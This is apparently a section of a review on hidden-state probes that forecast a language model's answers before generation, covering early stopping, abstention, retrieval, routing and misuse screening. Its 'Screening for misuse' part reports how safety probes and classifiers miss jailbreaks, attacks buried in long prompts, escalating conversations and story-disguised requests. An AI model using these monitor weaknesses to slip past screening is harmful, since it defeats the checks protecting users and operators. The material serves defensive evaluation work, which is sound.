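Ashok and May built an early-stopping system for models that write an explanation before they answer. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 27 datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. As in their tests described earlier, a linear probe predicted the model's eventual answer. If the probe was confident enough, the system returned that answer without having the model write anything. Otherwise, the model wrote its explanation and answer as usual.

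Compared with always writing the explanation, this method reduced the number of passes through the model by 65% on average and by at least 4.7% on every dataset. Accuracy rose by 0.46 points on average and never fell by more than 1.34 points. Accuracy can rise because the model is more often wrong when the probe mispredicts its answer, so replacing that answer sometimes helps.

The comparison omits the obvious alternative of asking the model for its answer without an explanation, which would also avoid most of the text. All of these tasks have a short list of possible answers, and Ashok and May reduced the multiple-choice questions to two options each. An explanation may be of little use when the task is to tell whether a film review is positive. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect unneeded explanations, which a user could drop without training a probe.

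For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Ashok and May also trained the probe and set its cutoff on every dataset except the one they tested. The saving averaged 81%, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. The 81% covers fewer datasets than the 65%, so the two aren't directly comparable. But if the probe really was confident more often on unfamiliar data, it may have been overconfident, which would fit the larger loss of accuracy.

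### The "provable guarantee"

Ashok and May write that their probes predict only when there is "a provable guarantee on the estimation error". They base this on conformal prediction, a method that uses a validation set to turn a classifier's scores into sets of plausible labels. For each of n validation cases, it computes

s = 1 − (probability the classifier gave to the true label)

It then sorts these values and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. With 999 cases and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 900th smallest value. For a new case, the method computes s for every possible label and keeps the labels whose s is at or below the cutoff. If the new case is exchangeable with the validation cases, which roughly means it comes from the same source, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

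That probability is an average over all cases, including those where the set contains several labels. An early-stopping system can give a forecast only when the set contains exactly one label. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. For 800 of them, the set contains both answers, so it always includes the true one. For the other 200, the set contains one answer, which is right 100 times. The sets contain the true answer in 900 of 1,000 cases, which meets a 90% guarantee, but half of the system's forecasts are wrong.

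Ashok and May actually used a different rule. They looked for the lowest confidence cutoff at which at least 90% of the validation forecasts above it were right. This targets the right quantity, the error rate among the cases where the probe gives a forecast. But the 90% is an observed rate on one sample, not a bound on the true rate. If only 20 validation cases are above the cutoff and the probe is right on 18, this meets the rule, although the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. Searching many cutoffs for the lowest one that passes also favors cutoffs that pass by chance.

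The consistency of their JSON forecasts fell as low as 84%, below the target. A user who wants a real bound could choose the cutoff on one sample and compute a lower confidence limit on another. That limit would hold only for prompts like those in the sample. It would apply to how often the probe matches the model's answer, which may itself be wrong.

### Declining to answer

A system can use a forecast to decline a request in two cases. If the probe predicts that the model will decline, the system can decline immediately, without generating the model's response. Coverage limits how much generation this saves, and it was as low as 15% for unanswerable questions in Ashok and May's tests. If the probe predicts a wrong answer, the system can decline on the model's behalf, so the user no longer sees the answer the model would have given.

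Declining to answer the questions with the lowest scores prevents errors but also loses correct answers. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, a probe predicts which ones with an AUROC of 0.80 (a good result for trivia), and the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Declining the 200 lowest-scoring questions would prevent about 134 wrong answers and lose about 66 right ones. Accuracy on the remaining 800 would rise from 70% to 79%.

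Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth −c, and declining is worth 0, the system should answer only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 for c = 4. A medical service might set c far higher than a quiz game would.

Roy and colleagues suggest using probes for medical, legal and financial questions, where it is better to block an answer before the model writes it. A system can also let the model finish, check the answer and withhold it if the check fails. This takes longer and uses more compute, but in their tests, confidence computed from the finished answer usually detected errors better than the probe. The probe is most useful if the service shows text as the model writes it or must respond quickly. Roy and colleagues recommend combining the two signals, though they didn't test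 this.

### Fetching documents

A model that lacks a fact may answer correctly if the system first finds a relevant document and adds it to the prompt. Running a search for every question takes time and money, so the system could use a probe to search only when the model seems likely to fail. Miftakhova and Zaytsev list this as a use of pre-generation detection, and Roy and colleagues also suggest it.

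An example with invented numbers shows what such a trigger could gain. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and retrieved documents fix 60% of the wrong answers but spoil 5% of the right ones by distracting the model. Searching every time fixes 240 answers and spoils 30, for a net gain of 210. Now suppose a probe flags 75% of the questions the model would get wrong and 30% of the others. The system then searches 480 times, fixes 180 answers and spoils 9, for a net gain of 171, which is about four fifths of the benefit with fewer than half the searches.

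This assumes that documents help equally with every error the probe detects, which is unlikely. If the model fails at a calculation, an encyclopedia article won't help. A better training label would record whether the model is wrong without the document and right with it. Producing that label requires the model to answer each question twice.

The position of the documents also affects the amount of computation. If the system inserts them before the question, the model has to process the question again, because the question's hidden states now depend on the documents. If the system adds them after the question, causal attention lets the model reuse the states it has already computed.

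*FactCheckmate* uses its forecast to adjust the model's hidden state rather than to retrieve information. Its classifier predicts hallucinations from the prompt's hidden states, with over 70% accuracy on most of its balanced test sets. If the predicted chance of a factual answer is 0.3 or less, a second network adds a vector to the hidden state at the last prompt token. The researchers trained this network to move the state toward the one the model has after processing the question together with the correct answer.

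GPT-4o then compared the replies with and without the change. The changed replies won more often, by an average of 34.4 percentage points, but this doesn't measure how many answers were correct. The researchers say that exact matching missed partial improvements, such as a reply changing from "2025" to "May" when the reference is "May 2024". The new reply may be closer to the truth, but it still doesn't give the user the full date. A retrieved document could supply the missing year, but a general correction vector has no obvious source for it.

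### Choosing a model

Routing means choosing which of several models should answer a prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each candidate and sent each prompt to the model with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × expected cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. Their results include the prices needed for a realistic example. On 5,000 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B cost $3.28 and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort cost $11.78, a difference of $0.0017 per problem. If a correct answer is worth one cent, the expensive model is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by more than 17 points. A problem where the chances are 0.90 and 0.95 should go to the cheap model, and one where they are 0.40 and 0.85 should go to the expensive one.

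If 60% of the problems go to the cheap model and the rest to the expensive one, the expected cost per 1,000 problems is about $1.34 (600 × $0.00066 + 400 × $0.00236), compared with $2.36 for using the expensive model for everything. The true saving would probably be smaller, because harder problems tend to need longer answers. If a correct answer is worth ten cents instead of one, the required gain drops to 1.7 points, so nearly every problem where the expensive model has any advantage should go to that model.

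The table shows results for the full pool on MATH. Every method used a majority vote over five answers, and the router's costs include processing the prompt with every candidate model.

| Method | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
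| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice of model | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 (ignores cost) | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Router with perfect forecasts | 95.7% | $6.44 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that routing matches the best model at about 70% lower cost. That is correct when compared with using high effort for every problem, but using medium effort for every problem saves 71% and loses only 0.6 points. At λ = 0.10, the router solves about 35 more of the 5,000 problems than medium effort does, for 78 cents more. The result at λ = 0 is more impressive, because the router does better than any single model and still costs about a third less than high effort.

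The benefit of routing depends on how much the models differ. On the 30 AIME problems, where accuracy ranged from 10% to 93.3%, the router matched the best model at about 35% lower cost. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B was better than routing, because it reached 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, while the router needed $0.47 to reach the same accuracy.

A service can also route between models whose hidden states it can't read. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt through an open model and used its hidden states at the last prompt token to predict whether other models, including closed ones, would answer correctly. With states from Qwen3.5-122B, a simple probe's AUROC ranged from 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. The full router feeds such states to a small neural network that predicts success for all candidate models at once. The table shows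 how many points of accuracy this router and the best text-only router each gained over the best single model.

| Models to choose from | Best single model | Text router | Hidden-state router | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large models | 65.4% | +8.3 | +10.9 | 89.3% |
| 20 small models | 71.2% | +2.8 | +4.2 | 92.0% |
| 9 models of mixed size | 82.2% | +1.1 | +1.2 | 89.4% |

In the first group, the hidden-state router also cost 74.3% less than the most expensive model, compared with 69.5% for the text router. In the third group, every model answered over half the questions correctly, so there was little to gain from choosing among them. The two routers' margin there is about two questions in the test set.

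These results are good evidence that hidden states help with routing, but not that a model's states carry special information about its own success. The open model's states often predicted another model's success at least as well as that model's own states did. The text routers also used much smaller encoders, so some of the hidden states' advantage may come from using a larger model to process the question. Processing the prompt with the open model added only 0.76% to the cost for the large models.

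The weak transfer described earlier also affects routers. When Varshney and colleagues removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from the training data, accuracy on those questions fell by 11.4 points. Moving from science to humanities questions within one benchmark lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### Screening for misuse

Harmful prompts are rare, so a safety probe can flag more harmless prompts than harmful ones, a problem that routing mostly avoids. If 1% of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 900 harmful prompts and 4,950 harmless ones.

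| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, or 15%, are correct. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of flags would be correct. Yet this probe would have an AUROC of about 0.98 if its scores for harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width. A probe can therefore have an excellent AUROC on a balanced test set and still flag mostly innocent users when harmful prompts are rare.

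A second check on the flagged prompts can remove many of the false flags. Suppose a slower classifier confirms the flag on 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. That would leave 855 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about 90% of the flags would be correct, and the service would run the slower classifier on only 5.85% of prompts. The real figures would probably be worse, because the second classifier may make mistakes on the same harmless prompts as the probe. The second check also can't catch the 100 harmful prompts that the probe missed.

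A more selective design uses two cutoffs. The system passes prompts with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high ones, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the slower second classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this design at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini.

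The probes in their main comparison read the hidden states at every prompt token, not just the last, from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe they selected computes a weighted average of token scores within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. They trained it on labels for whether a request is an attack, so it doesn't forecast whether Gemini would comply. That can be an advantage for screening, since a company may want to know about attacks that the model would refuse.

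The table gives error rates for this probe, for a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
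| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe misses nearly every attack in long prompts because a short request has almost no effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe at the last token wouldn't have this problem, but it would work only if attention had carried the information to that token. Training on long prompts fixed the problem for another probe but made training 22 times as expensive.

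When choosing their cutoffs, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the selected probe's flags would be correct, given its error rates on short prompts. With a 5% false-alarm rate, under 2% would be correct.

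Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sending Flash about 8% of prompts, gave lower error than either alone. One combination did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The intervals around these error rates are wide and mostly overlap, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy. The last row of the table shows that neither classifier is close to robust against determined attackers.

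Kramár and colleagues also describe an earlier probe by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, which keeps a running average of token scores and uses its maximum, so it too reads more than the last token. Reading every state suits screening because an attack can appear anywhere in a prompt, and it adds little computation to processing the prompt. These probes support using hidden states for screening, but they aren't evidence that a forecast from the last prompt token alone would be good enough.

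### Keeping the forecasts reliable

Routing and declining use the probe's output as a probability, so it needs to match the actual success rate. Lugoloobi and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression on validation data with the probe's score as its only input. This normally leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged, but it can greatly change what the system should do. In the earlier example, where a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, an answer with a true 0.9 chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average, while one with a true 0.6 chance loses 1.0. If the probe reports 0.9 for both, the system would give both answers, even though the second kind loses points on average.

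Updating the model can invalidate the probe, because further training changes both the hidden states and the model's behavior. *FactCheckmate*'s classifier did poorly on models it wasn't trained on. A new probe trained on the updated model may not work as well as the old one did. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes on four versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Their AUROCs on MATH were 0.77 for the base model, 0.84 for the chat version, 0.85 for the mathematics version and 0.74 for the reasoning version.

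After a model update, a probe for harmful requests can be retrained with its old labels and recomputed hidden states. Retraining a probe for correctness or refusal takes more work, because it also needs new replies from the updated model and new grades for them. A change to the chat template can also require retraining, because it may put a different token at the end of the prompt.

Acting on a probe's forecasts makes it harder to notice when the probe stops working. If the system declines a question, nobody learns whether the model would have answered it correctly, so the outcome data cover only the prompts that the system let through. For low-risk uses, the operator can let the model answer a small random share of prompts regardless of the forecast, and compare the outcomes with the forecasts. For misuse, people can review a random sample of the prompts that were let through, although the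 sample has to be large if attacks are rare.

Finally, using the forecast requires access to the model's hidden states. A company that runs its own model has this access, but customers who use a model through a commercial API usually receive only text and perhaps some token probabilities. Varshney and colleagues get around this when forecasting correctness by running a second, open model. Their approach should also work for detecting harmful requests, but it is less promising for forecasting whether a particular closed model will refuse, because refusal depends on that model's own safety training.
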